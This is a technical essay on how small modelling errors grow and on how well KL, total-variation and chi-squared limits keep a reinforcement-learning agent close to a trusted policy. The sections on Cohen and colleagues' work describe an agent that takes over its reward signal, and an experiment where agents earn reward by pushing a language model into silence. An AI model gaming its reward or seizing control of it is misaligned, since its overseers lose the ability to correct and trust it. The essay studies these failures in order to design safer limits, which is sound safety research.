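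Over infinitely many tosses, the two distributions are mutually singular, meaning that each puts all its probability on a set of sequences that has probability zero under the other. This follows from the law of large numbers, since the share of heads tends to 0.501 with probability 1 under the true distribution and to 0.5 with probability 1 under the model. Further observations don't help, because the model assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair, and no data can change that.

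Even if the model improved with every toss, the error would vanish in the limit only if it improved fast enough. By Kakutani's theorem, if the observations are independent and each has the same possible outcomes under both distributions, then the distributions over the infinite sequence are either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular. For coins that are close to fair, which case holds depends on whether the sum of the squared errors in the bias is finite. If the error at toss $m$ is $0.001/m$, the sum is finite and merging occurs. If the error is $0.001/\sqrt m$, the sum is infinite, and the distributions are singular although the one-step error tends to zero.

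Guarantees about the long run can therefore fail completely. The probability that the long-run share of heads exceeds one half is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for any coin biased toward heads. A less artificial example is a fund that starts with 10,000 units, pays out 1 unit for every head and receives 1.002 units for every tail. With a fair coin, the fund gains 0.001 units per toss on average and has about a two in a billion chance of ever running out of money. If the probability of heads is 0.501 instead, the fund loses about 0.001 units per toss on average and is certain to run out eventually, typically after about ten million tosses.

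### When the truth is not in the model class

A forecaster that considers other biases would notice the problem long before the fund ran out of money, but how much this helps depends on which biases it considers. Suppose it allows only 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. After a million tosses of the 0.501 coin, it typically favours 0.50 over either alternative by odds of more than $10^{50}$ to 1. It is almost certain of a false hypothesis, and more data makes it more certain. This is typical of Bayesian learning from independent observations when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. As QuantEcon notes for a similar case, the forecaster settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, and its predictions stay wrong.

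A prior that gives every bias between 0 and 1 equal density does better in the long run. Under this prior, every number of heads from 0 to $n$ has probability $1/(n+1)$. Given the number of heads, all orders are equally likely under both the forecaster's distribution and the true one, so the true probability of a sequence is at most $n+1$ times the forecaster's. This bound still grows without limit, but slowly. The total KL divergence after $n$ tosses is at most $\ln(n+1)$, which is about 13.8 nats for a million tosses and 16.1 for ten million. The forecaster with three biases, starting with equal weights, has a total of only about 3 nats after a million tosses, but about 21 after ten million.

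This works because the truth belongs to the family of independent tosses with a fixed bias, even though no single member has positive weight. A small departure from the family removes the protection. If the coin is fair but a hidden mechanism forces every thousandth toss to be heads, each forced toss adds about 0.69 nats to the forecaster's loss relative to the truth. The total reaches almost 700 nats after a million tosses and grows in proportion to the number of tosses. The designer could add this mechanism to the hypotheses, but the truth might contain a different one. A computer that is part of the world it predicts can't hold an exact model of every such detail, so for a real agent the weight $w$ on the exact truth is probably zero.

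For this reason, some theories of learning don't assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. One approach doesn't even assume that a true distribution exists. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for two forecasters who repeatedly announce probabilities for the infinite future. Either their forecasts converge in total variation or the observations discredit at least one forecaster. (In this branch of probability theory, a forecaster is usually discredited when somebody who bets at the forecaster's odds, without risking more than a fixed stake, becomes arbitrarily rich.) The theorem holds even if neither forecaster puts any weight on the truth, but it doesn't guarantee that two forecasters who agree are right.

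Another approach, used in infra-Bayesianism, replaces each exact hypothesis with a set of distributions and guarantees a result for every distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis might be that the probability of heads lies between 0.49 and 0.51 at every toss, whatever happened before. The 0.501 coin satisfies this hypothesis, and so does a coin whose bias drifts within that range. The guarantee has to cover the worst case in the set, so the fund's margin of 0.002 per tail would not be enough. The fund would have to receive more than about 1.041 units for every tail to gain money on average at every toss, whichever of these coins it faced.

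## Does a KL limit to a learned imitation of safe behaviour keep an agent safe?

A KL limit restricts how far an agent $\pi$ can diverge from a base policy $B$, which imitates a trusted policy $T$. The agent may pursue its reward in any way that keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert B)$ at or below $b$ nats.

### What a KL budget buys

Suppose for the moment that the imitation is perfect, so that $B=T$. An event that is impossible under $B$ then stays impossible on any finite budget. If the event has a positive probability $p$ under $B$, the cheapest way to raise it to $q$ is to scale up all outcomes in the event by one factor and scale down all others by another. The cost is

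$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Setting this equal to the budget gives the highest probability that the agent can reach.

| Probability under $B$ | Budget 0.1 nat | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an event has probability $p$ under the trusted policy, a KL budget of $\ln(1/p)$ nats is enough for the agent to make it certain. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is only 20.7 nats. Making a catastrophe a thousand times rarer under the trusted policy raises the required budget by only 6.9 nats. A finite KL limit completely rules out only events that have probability zero under the trusted policy.

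The KL limit has to cover everything the agent does in total, because KL divergence adds up from step to step. A cap of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

The reference point also has to stay fixed. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on adapting robot-control models, gives an example where each update moves the mean of a Gaussian policy by a vector $v$. Each new version is $\|v\|^2/2$ nats from the previous one, but after $K$ updates the policy is $K^2\|v\|^2/2$ nats from where it started. If $v$ has length 0.1, each update is only 0.005 nats, but a hundred of them leave the policy 50 nats from its starting point. According to the paper, even a bound against a fixed reference does not guarantee anything about collisions or forces without further assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

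### The direction of imitation training

When $B$ is only a learned copy of $T$, maximum likelihood keeps $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert B)$ small, and this limits how much probability $B$ can waste on things that $T$ never does. Let $Z$ be the set of those things. $T$ gives probability 1 to everything outside $Z$, and $B$ gives it $1-B(Z)$, so $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert B)\ge\ln\frac{1}{1-B(Z)}$. Rearranged,

$$B(Z)\le1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert B)}.$$

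With an imitation error of 0.001 nats, the learned imitation can therefore assign a total probability of up to about 0.001 to actions that the trusted policy never takes. A KL limit of 1 nat lets the agent raise that probability from 0.001 to 0.22, and a limit of 6.9 nats lets it take such actions all the time.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, starting from the fact that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For any $\varepsilon>0$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert B)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert B)$ can both be at most $\varepsilon$ while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert T)$ is infinite. This happens, for example, when the only choice is whether to press a button, and the trusted policy $T$ never presses it while the base policy $B$ and the agent $\pi$ both press it with probability $\varepsilon/2$.

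The agent in that example is nearly harmless even though its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, it presses the button one time in 2,000. But if the agent aims to press the button, a KL limit of 1 nat lets it raise the probability to about 0.20, and a limit of 7.6 nats lets it press the button every time.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that calculating $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert T)$ requires access to the expert's policy. Demonstrations only let a designer evaluate $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert\pi)$, so the paper constrains that instead. By the argument above, keeping $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert\pi)$ below $\delta$ keeps the agent's probability of forbidden actions below $1-e^{-\delta}$. However, this divergence is an average over states that the expert visited, so the constraint doesn't limit what the agent does in states that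 no demonstration covers.

### Unprecedented events

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about such situations. Their base policy is an idealised Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the demonstrator's actions. A program $\ell$ bits long gets prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler programs count for more. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly. The agent maximises a utility function that doesn't quite match what its designers want.

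Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise from the history so far and that has never happened before. The theorem is that when $E$ happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible expected utility while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence for the rest of the agent's life. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any program in the mixture and make a modified copy. The copy behaves like the original until $E$ happens, and then runs a search for a policy with nearly maximal utility. Call that policy $\pi^*$.
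2. The copy is longer than the original by at most $\Delta$ bits, which have to describe $E$, the utility function, the target level of utility and the search procedure. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Since $E$ has never happened, the copy and the original gave identical probabilities to all the demonstrator's past actions. Bayesian updating leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, however much data there is.
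4. Every program has such a copy, so the copies together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior weight. Once $E$ happens they all follow $\pi^*$, so $B(A)\ge2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(A)$ for every set $A$ of future action sequences.

It follows that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert B)\le\Delta\ln2$ nats. With natural logarithms, the bound printed in the theorem is about twice as large, but the proof gives this tighter one. The inequality in the last step is the same one that kept a Bayesian forecaster's errors small when the truth had positive weight. Here it applies to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will suddenly start maximising a flawed utility function, so the agent can behave that way with only a small KL divergence from $B$.

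The agent can also copy the base policy exactly until something unprecedented happens. Copying adds no KL divergence, so the agent can then use the whole KL budget.

More demonstrations barely help. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound, and a longer history only uses up simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "this is step $N$", which is always unprecedented at step $N$, and the fact that some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite huge datasets.

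How worrying this is depends on $\Delta$. The fixed part covers a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements, and the paper calls it small. But even 125 bytes of code is 1,000 bits, which makes the bound 693 nats. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 14 bits, which is too short for almost any program, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent under this limit can follow $\pi^*$ with certainty. The agent can still follow $\pi^*$ with a smaller probability, though. Because KL divergence is convex, an agent that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $q$ and the base policy otherwise has a KL divergence of at most $q\Delta\ln2$ from the base policy. With a limit of 10 nats and $\Delta=1{,}000$, $q$ can be 1.4%, which is a high probability if $\pi^*$ is catastrophic.

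Another part of $\Delta$ is harder to judge because the search requires the product of the target utility and the Bayesian model's probability for the history so far, which could take many bits to write down. The target can be chosen to make this product simple, though that may lower the utility. The theorem is also about utility, and the link from utility to harm is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues argue for it with the example of an agent whose utility is the sum of its rewards and which could permanently secure maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal away from people.

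Neural networks can fail in the opposite way to this open-minded imitator. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained Gaussian policies by maximum likelihood on demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Away from the demonstrations, the policies' predicted variance collapsed towards zero when it should have grown. As the variance shrinks, the KL penalty for departing from the base policy grows rapidly. If the agent's mean action differs from the base policy's by 1, reducing both standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 50 nats to 5,000.

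Such a penalty holds the agent tightly to the network's guess in states where the guess is poor, and nobody has checked that the guess is safe. Rudner and colleagues, who were interested in learning speed, fixed the problem with a base policy whose variance grows in unfamiliar states. Their agents learned much better. The fix can both help and harm safety, because it stops holding the agent tightly to a poor guess but also gives the agent more freedom in unfamiliar states.

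### Limits in total variation

A total variation (TV) limit is worse than a KL limit, even when the base policy is perfect. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises its utility subject to a TV limit, only the optimal actions for that utility become more likely than under the base policy. Moving a given amount of probability to an action adds the same amount to the TV distance whether the base policy takes that action often or never. The agent therefore takes probability from low-scoring actions and puts all of it on the highest-scoring ones.

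With a TV limit of 0.01, an agent can give probability 0.01 to a catastrophe that the trusted policy never causes. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL limit of 0.0002 nats also keeps TV within 0.01, but it rules out that catastrophe. Under the same KL limit, the agent could raise the probability of an event from $10^{-9}$ under the trusted policy to only about 0.00002.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

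Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model. Their base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

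Ordinary KL penalties were hard to tune because they stopped restraining the agent once it found a rewarding strategy. So the team built the limit into the network, which received a KL budget for the whole episode and couldn't exceed it. They trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty line from the student, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. Short exchanges also fit more rewards into 256 tokens. The first few silences added a lot to the KL divergence because Mixtral gave them low probability. Once the transcript showed a pattern of mutual silence, Mixtral gave further silence high probability, so each one added almost nothing. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With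 10 nats, starting the silence used up nearly the whole limit, and the agent succeeded only part of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's conversation better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. It rated the 20-nat agent's conversation more complex than the base model's in only 4% of pairs.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length without raising the total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to make the agent more human-like. They therefore recommend that developers think about the total divergence of an episode instead of the divergence per token.

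Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the human text Mixtral learned from, even though it stays within 10 nats of Mixtral itself. A policy that only produces conversations of a kind making up a share $s$ of the training data is at least $\ln(1/s)$ nats from that data, which is about 10 nats for a share of one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody measured the share, and the 10-nat agent wasn't always silent.

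The evidence is thin in other ways. The team ran three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to get much reward. Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator, although its training minimises the same divergence. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's step that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because their reward is nearly maximal, since silence would be simple under any reward. The agents do show that a modest KL limit can leave enough room to switch a language model into a simple pattern, which it then continues with almost no further divergence.

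A reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales. For example, it could apply to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, since a strange conversation might have a strange summary. However, summarising two distributions of texts in the same way can never increase the KL divergence between them, so the token-level budget already limits the divergence between summaries. A second penalty could help only if it had a tighter budget or if its base policy were trained separately on summaries of human text.

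### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator ranks programs by posterior weight and keeps a list of the plausible ones. A program is on the list if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every program ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any program on the list gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

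Suppose that a car meets an obstacle and two equally weighted models of the trusted driver are on the list.

| | Brake | Swerve | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

If model 1 is right, the trusted driver never accelerates here. An agent with a limit on its KL divergence from the Bayesian average can still accelerate every time if the limit is at least $\ln(1/0.15)$, or about 1.9 nats. If the limit is on its divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead, the agent can't accelerate under any finite limit.

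The general guarantee is just as direct. If the true program has prior weight $w$ and $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it stays on the list forever. While it is there, the minimum can't exceed the true probability, so $B(a)\le T(a)$ for every action, and hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert T)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert B).$$

Any budget measured against this base policy is at least as strict as the same budget measured against the trusted policy. Quantilizers also need a one-sided bound of this kind, which maximum likelihood can't provide. The construction also protects against unprecedented events. When the modified copies start to disagree with the original programs, a Bayesian average leaves some probability for the agent to amplify, whereas taking the minimum leads to a request for help.

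The KL limit makes the agent depend on people. In the example, an agent that refuses to ask for help uses up at least $\ln(1/0.7)=0.36$ nats on that one decision, so a limit of 10 nats would allow 28 such refusals. The designer therefore has to let the agent stop and ask.

Requests become rarer because the cubes of the help probabilities, summed over all time steps, have a finite total, so the probability exceeds 0.1 only finitely many times. But the total number of requests may still be infinite. For example, a help probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ satisfies the condition and produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

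The condition on $\alpha$ is also strict. If the shortest program for the trusted policy has 1,000 bits, $w$ is about $10^{-301}$ and $\alpha$ must be even smaller. The imitator would then need overwhelming evidence to drop any hypothesis, and it would probably ask for help at nearly every step for a very long time. If none of the available programs matches the trusted policy exactly, $w$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

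Cohen and colleagues call the imitator intractable and have no experiments with it. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the list of programs, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis. They also concede that tying an agent to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

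### Chi-squared penalties

Other researchers have kept the ordinary base policy and changed the divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the likelihood ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\Vert B)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{B(a)}\right]-1.$$

If the agent makes an action 22,000 times as likely as the base policy does, that action counts as 10 in the KL average and as 22,000 in the chi-squared average. We can compare the two limits fairly by setting each just high enough to allow a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of the base policy's actions.

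| Limit | An event of probability $10^{-9}$ under $B$ can reach | An event of probability 0.001 under $B$ can reach |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 4.6 nats | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared of 99 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood ratio of 100 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

A chi-squared limit works much better than a KL limit for harms that the base policy correctly treats as very rare. It also handles many heavy-tailed harms that a KL limit doesn't, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the agent can raise expected damage by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}_B(h)}$, which is finite whenever the variance is. But as the last column shows, if the 0.001 is an imitation error, on actions that the trusted policy never takes, the agent can still take them a third of the time.

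*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues for a chi-squared penalty because of errors in the reward model. The penalty adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence and multiplies the sum by a weight $\beta$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under this penalty makes any action at most about $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the base policy. With KL alone, the factor can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is roughly 21 with the combined penalty and 485 million with KL alone.

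In one of their examples, the base policy chooses a decent action, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, have probability 1/2,000 each, and a fourth action, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 comparisons contains neither rare action, and a reward model trained on such a dataset can easily mix them up and give the worthless one a value of 1. With $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalised agent then picks the worthless rare action 96% of the time. Under the mixed penalty, the agent picks it about 0.5% of the time and otherwise almost always picks the decent action. Huang and colleagues prove that a training method based on the mixed penalty competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

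Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related guarantee for flawed rewards in general. They assume that the flawed reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true one under the base policy. If the agent's flawed reward rises by $g$ standard deviations, its true reward rises by at least

$$\frac1r\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With $r=0.9$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the agent provably improves on the base policy if $g$ exceeds 0.44. The theorem requires the agent to do only things that the base policy might do, and it uses the base policy as its yardstick, so it can't detect a base policy that is itself unsafe. The divergence also has to compare how often each policy reaches each situation and acts in it. Comparing their choices within each situation isn't enough.

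In experiments on five tasks, applying the penalty to situations and actions together mattered more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. In a simulation of insulin dosing, agents with no penalty scored −599 on the true reward and the base policy scored −73. Agents penalised only on their choices within each situation scored about −73 with KL and −75 with chi-squared. Penalising situations and actions together raised the scores to −49 with KL and −48 with chi-squared. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL in training a language model (16.9 against 16.8, with 16.4 for the base policy), but KL gave the best result in a pandemic simulation. These scores slightly overstate how well every method would do in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A designer with only the flawed reward couldn't have identified that weight.

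## What changes when an agent updates on observations and acts over many steps?

An agent usually uses a distribution more than once, conditioning it on what it observes and facing the same errors again at every step. Both conditioning and repetition can turn a small error into a large one, so controlling the error may require a different distance.

### Rare evidence

Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the agent's model, with $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=e$. After observing an event $E$, the agent gives another event $A$ the probability $Q(A|E)$. The error in this conditional probability splits into two parts:

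$$P(A|E)-Q(A|E)=\frac{P(A\cap E)-Q(A\cap E)}{P(E)}+Q(A|E)\,\frac{Q(E)-P(E)}{P(E)}.$$

Neither numerator can exceed $e$ in size, so

$$|P(A|E)-Q(A|E)|\le\frac{2e}{P(E)}.$$

The factor 2 is unnecessary. If we write $q$ for $Q(A|E)$ and collect the terms for $A\cap E$ and for the rest of $E$, the numerator becomes an average, with weights $1-q$ and $q$, of two numbers that are each at most $e$, so the error is at most $e/P(E)$. A model reaches this limit if it moves probability $e$ from one part of $E$ to another.

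Suppose an alarm sounds in one run out of 10,000. If a model has a TV error of 0.00001, its probability that the alarm is genuine can be off by 0.1. With a TV error of 0.0001, that probability could be completely wrong, even though the model's forecasts before the alarm were off by at most 0.0001. Emergencies are rare almost by definition, so the bound is weakest in the situations where the agent's decision matters most.

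A particular long record of observations is also improbable. Any exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability below one in a million, so a TV error of one in a million in the joint distribution of tosses and outcomes could ruin the forecast made after seeing that sequence.

When the total variation (TV) distance $e$ between $P$ and a second distribution is small, their forecasts stay close after most sequences drawn from $P$. Averaged over the observations that $P$ generates, the TV distance between the two conditional distributions is at most $2e$. By Markov's inequality, the probability under $P$ of an observation that leads to a conditional error above $t$ is at most $2e/t$. For $e=10^{-6}$ and $t=0.1$, that is at most one in 50,000.

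### A gap around the observed point

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give an example in which a tiny change to a model reverses its conclusion. A Bayesian statistician wants to know the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The model has a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and for each $\theta$ the data have the density

$$f(x,\theta)=(1-\theta)\Big(1+\tfrac1\theta\Big)(1-x)^{1/\theta}+\theta\Big(1+\tfrac1{1-\theta}\Big)x^{1/(1-\theta)}.$$

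Nearly all the probability lies near $x=1$ when $\theta$ is close to 1, and near $x=0$ when $\theta$ is close to 0. The prior on $\theta$ is uniform. The statistician observes a single data point at 1/2, with high but finite precision.

The second model is the same except for a narrow gap around 1/2. Inside the gap, the density is a billion times lower for every $\theta$ below 0.999, and unchanged for the rest. At any $\theta$, the two densities differ in TV by at most 0.75 times the width of the gap. For a gap one millionth wide, that is less than one in a million. If the measurement is precise enough to place the data point inside the gap, working out the integrals gives:

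| | Original model | Model with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that $\theta\ge0.999$, before the observation | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The same, after the observation | 0.0000012 | 0.999 |
| Expected mean, before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected mean, after | 0.5 | 0.998 |

Parameters near 1 assign the observation a low probability in both models. In the second model, every other parameter assigns it a far lower one, so updating on the observation shifts most of the probability to parameters near 1. If the gap instead applied to every parameter except those near 0, the expected mean would move towards 0.

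The conditioning bound permits this. If the measurement interval fills the gap, the probability of the observation and the TV error of the joint distribution are both about 0.42 times the gap's width. So $e/P(E)$ is about 1, and the bound allows any change.

The general theorem covers almost any quantity and any number of data points, provided that no parameter value concentrates probability on a single point. For every tolerance $\alpha$, if the data are recorded precisely enough, the posterior expectations of models within $\alpha$ of the original span the whole range of values the prior allows. Owhadi and colleagues call this brittleness. It occurs whether $\alpha$ is a distance in TV or in the Prokhorov metric, which corresponds to weak convergence.

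They contrast it with problems that have finitely many outcomes. Suppose a bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91. Someone who miscounts the coins by two and doesn't notice that the "fair" coins land tails 51% of the time still gets nearly the right answer. These errors change the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis by a modest factor, whereas the gap changes it by a factor of a billion.

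### Stability when the likelihood is fixed

Other researchers have proved that Bayesian inference is stable, and their theorems don't contradict the brittleness results, because they perturb different things. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, first keeps the likelihood fixed and changes only the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter, here scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Let $Z$ be its average under the original prior. Then

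$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{posteriors})\le\frac2Z\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{priors}).$$

This is the conditioning bound with $Z$ in place of $P(E)$, and again a more careful argument removes the 2. Using $Z$ helps a great deal because it depends only on how much worse the average parameter predicts the data than the best one. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, a particular sequence of 20 tosses with ten heads has a probability of $2.6\times10^{-7}$, but $Z$ is 0.27.

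| Tosses, half of them heads | $Z$ | Largest posterior error from a prior error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | 0.8 |

The posterior is continuous in the prior under TV when the data are fixed, but the guarantee for a fixed prior error weakens as data accumulate. Sprungk explains why this must happen when the parameter is continuous. Removing all prior mass from a small enough neighborhood of the true parameter changes the prior by an arbitrarily small TV distance. With enough data, the original posterior concentrates on the true parameter and the altered posterior concentrates somewhere outside that neighborhood, so the TV distance between them tends to 1.

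Sprungk also considers changes to the likelihood, but measures them after the data are known, as the average change in the log-likelihood under the prior. The gap is large by this measure because it lowers the log-likelihood by $\ln 10^9\approx20.7$ for 99.9% of the parameters. Sprungk's bound on the posterior's TV error is then about 37, which is too large to rule anything out. Owhadi and colleagues measure the same change as a shift in the distribution of all the data that might have appeared, and by that measure it is tiny. Sprungk notes that the distance used to measure the perturbation plays a crucial role in the brittleness theorems generally.

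Earlier work by Stuart and by Latz showed that the posterior depends continuously on the observed data under mild conditions. Sprungk extends this work with a bound in Wasserstein distance, for likelihoods that vary smoothly and parameters that lie within a bounded distance of each other. This bound is useful when the unknown is a function, such as the conductivity of the ground at every point of a site. Two priors over functions that differ only slightly in one setting often share no outcomes, which makes the TV bound useless. According to *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025), the Wasserstein result has been used to bound the error of posteriors computed with a generative adversarial network.

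### Can the worst models be dismissed?

One objection to the brittleness theorems is that they rely on a model with a gap exactly where the data fell, and nobody would write down such a model before seeing the data. In a longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan reply that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would dismiss all of robust Bayesian statistics. Saying that these cases depend "too much" on the data would be circular unless one could define "too much" without referring to the brittleness itself.

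The reply is a fair defence of worst-case analysis, but it doesn't make the worst case likely. If an error in the model has a fixed location, the data will rarely land on it. The bound on the average conditional error makes this precise, and it applies to any model whose joint distribution of parameters and data is close to the true one in TV. Owhadi and colleagues concede that robustness can be measured in other ways, such as by how the posterior varies over randomly drawn data. For a safety case, the objection is weakest when something searches for the model's errors, as an optimiser or an attacker does.

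Another objection is that the worst models make the observed data absurdly improbable. To test whether this explains the brittleness, Owhadi and colleagues consider a quantity between 0 and 1 and ask for the probability that it is at least 3/4. The prior fixes only the expected mean, at 3/8, so before any data this probability can be at most 1/2. They admit only models that give the data a probability within a factor of $\alpha$ of a reference value. Two such models can differ by a factor of up to $\alpha^2$ in the probability they give the data, so the data can multiply the odds by at most $\alpha^2$. As the measurements become more precise, the highest possible posterior probability tends to 0.8 for $\alpha=2$ and 0.99 for $\alpha=10$.

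With $\alpha=1$, the answer stays at 1/2, but the agent can't learn anything because every model predicts the data equally well. If the factor, now called $\gamma$, applies to each of $n$ data points separately, the odds can change by a factor of up to $\gamma^{2n}$. Even for $\gamma=1.01$, the highest answer is 0.88 after 100 data points and 0.99995 after 500. So bounding the likelihood ratio for each observation fixes the one-observation example but doesn't prevent large changes after many observations. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

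How precisely the data have to be recorded also matters. In a related theorem, the statistician knows the prior distribution of the first $k$ moments of the unknown distribution (the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on) and nothing else. The highest possible posterior mean after one observation with precision $\delta$ is at least

$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. With one moment, a precision of about one millionth is enough to push this above 0.9. With ten moments, it takes a precision of about $2\times10^{-44}$, which no instrument or ordinary computer number provides. The formula is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that coarser data are safe, but Owhadi and colleagues read it as a sign that brittleness fades when enough moments are known. They suggest that robust inference may call for coarse models rather than highly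 detailed ones.

The problem matters more for an agent that updates repeatedly, because each posterior becomes the next prior. Suppose the agent approximates each posterior with a TV error of one in a million, and $Z=1/2$ at every update. In the worst case, each update doubles the existing error and adds a new approximation error. The bound on the total error is about 0.002 after ten updates and exceeds 1 after nineteen. For this reason, Owhadi and colleagues warn that an algorithm that approximates posteriors accurately in TV may still be unstable when applied repeatedly.

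### Traps over a long horizon

Errors also build up when the agent never updates its model. Suppose that, in theory, a system never enters a trap, a state that it can't leave. In practice it enters the trap with probability 0.0001 at each step. The TV error per step is 0.0001. The probability that the system is trapped within $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n,$$

which is 0.095 for 1,000 steps, 0.63 for 10,000 and 0.99995 for 100,000. The system is certain to be trapped eventually.

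If the error in each step is at most $e$ in TV, the probability of any event within $n$ steps changes by at most $ne$. The guarantee is therefore continuous for a fixed horizon, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $n$. Keeping this bound to one in a million over 10,000 steps requires an error of at most $10^{-10}$ per step. For a guarantee without a time limit, no positive error is small enough. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves the discontinuity with a two-state version of this system. The probability of ending up in the second state is 0 in the exact system and 1 for every positive error.

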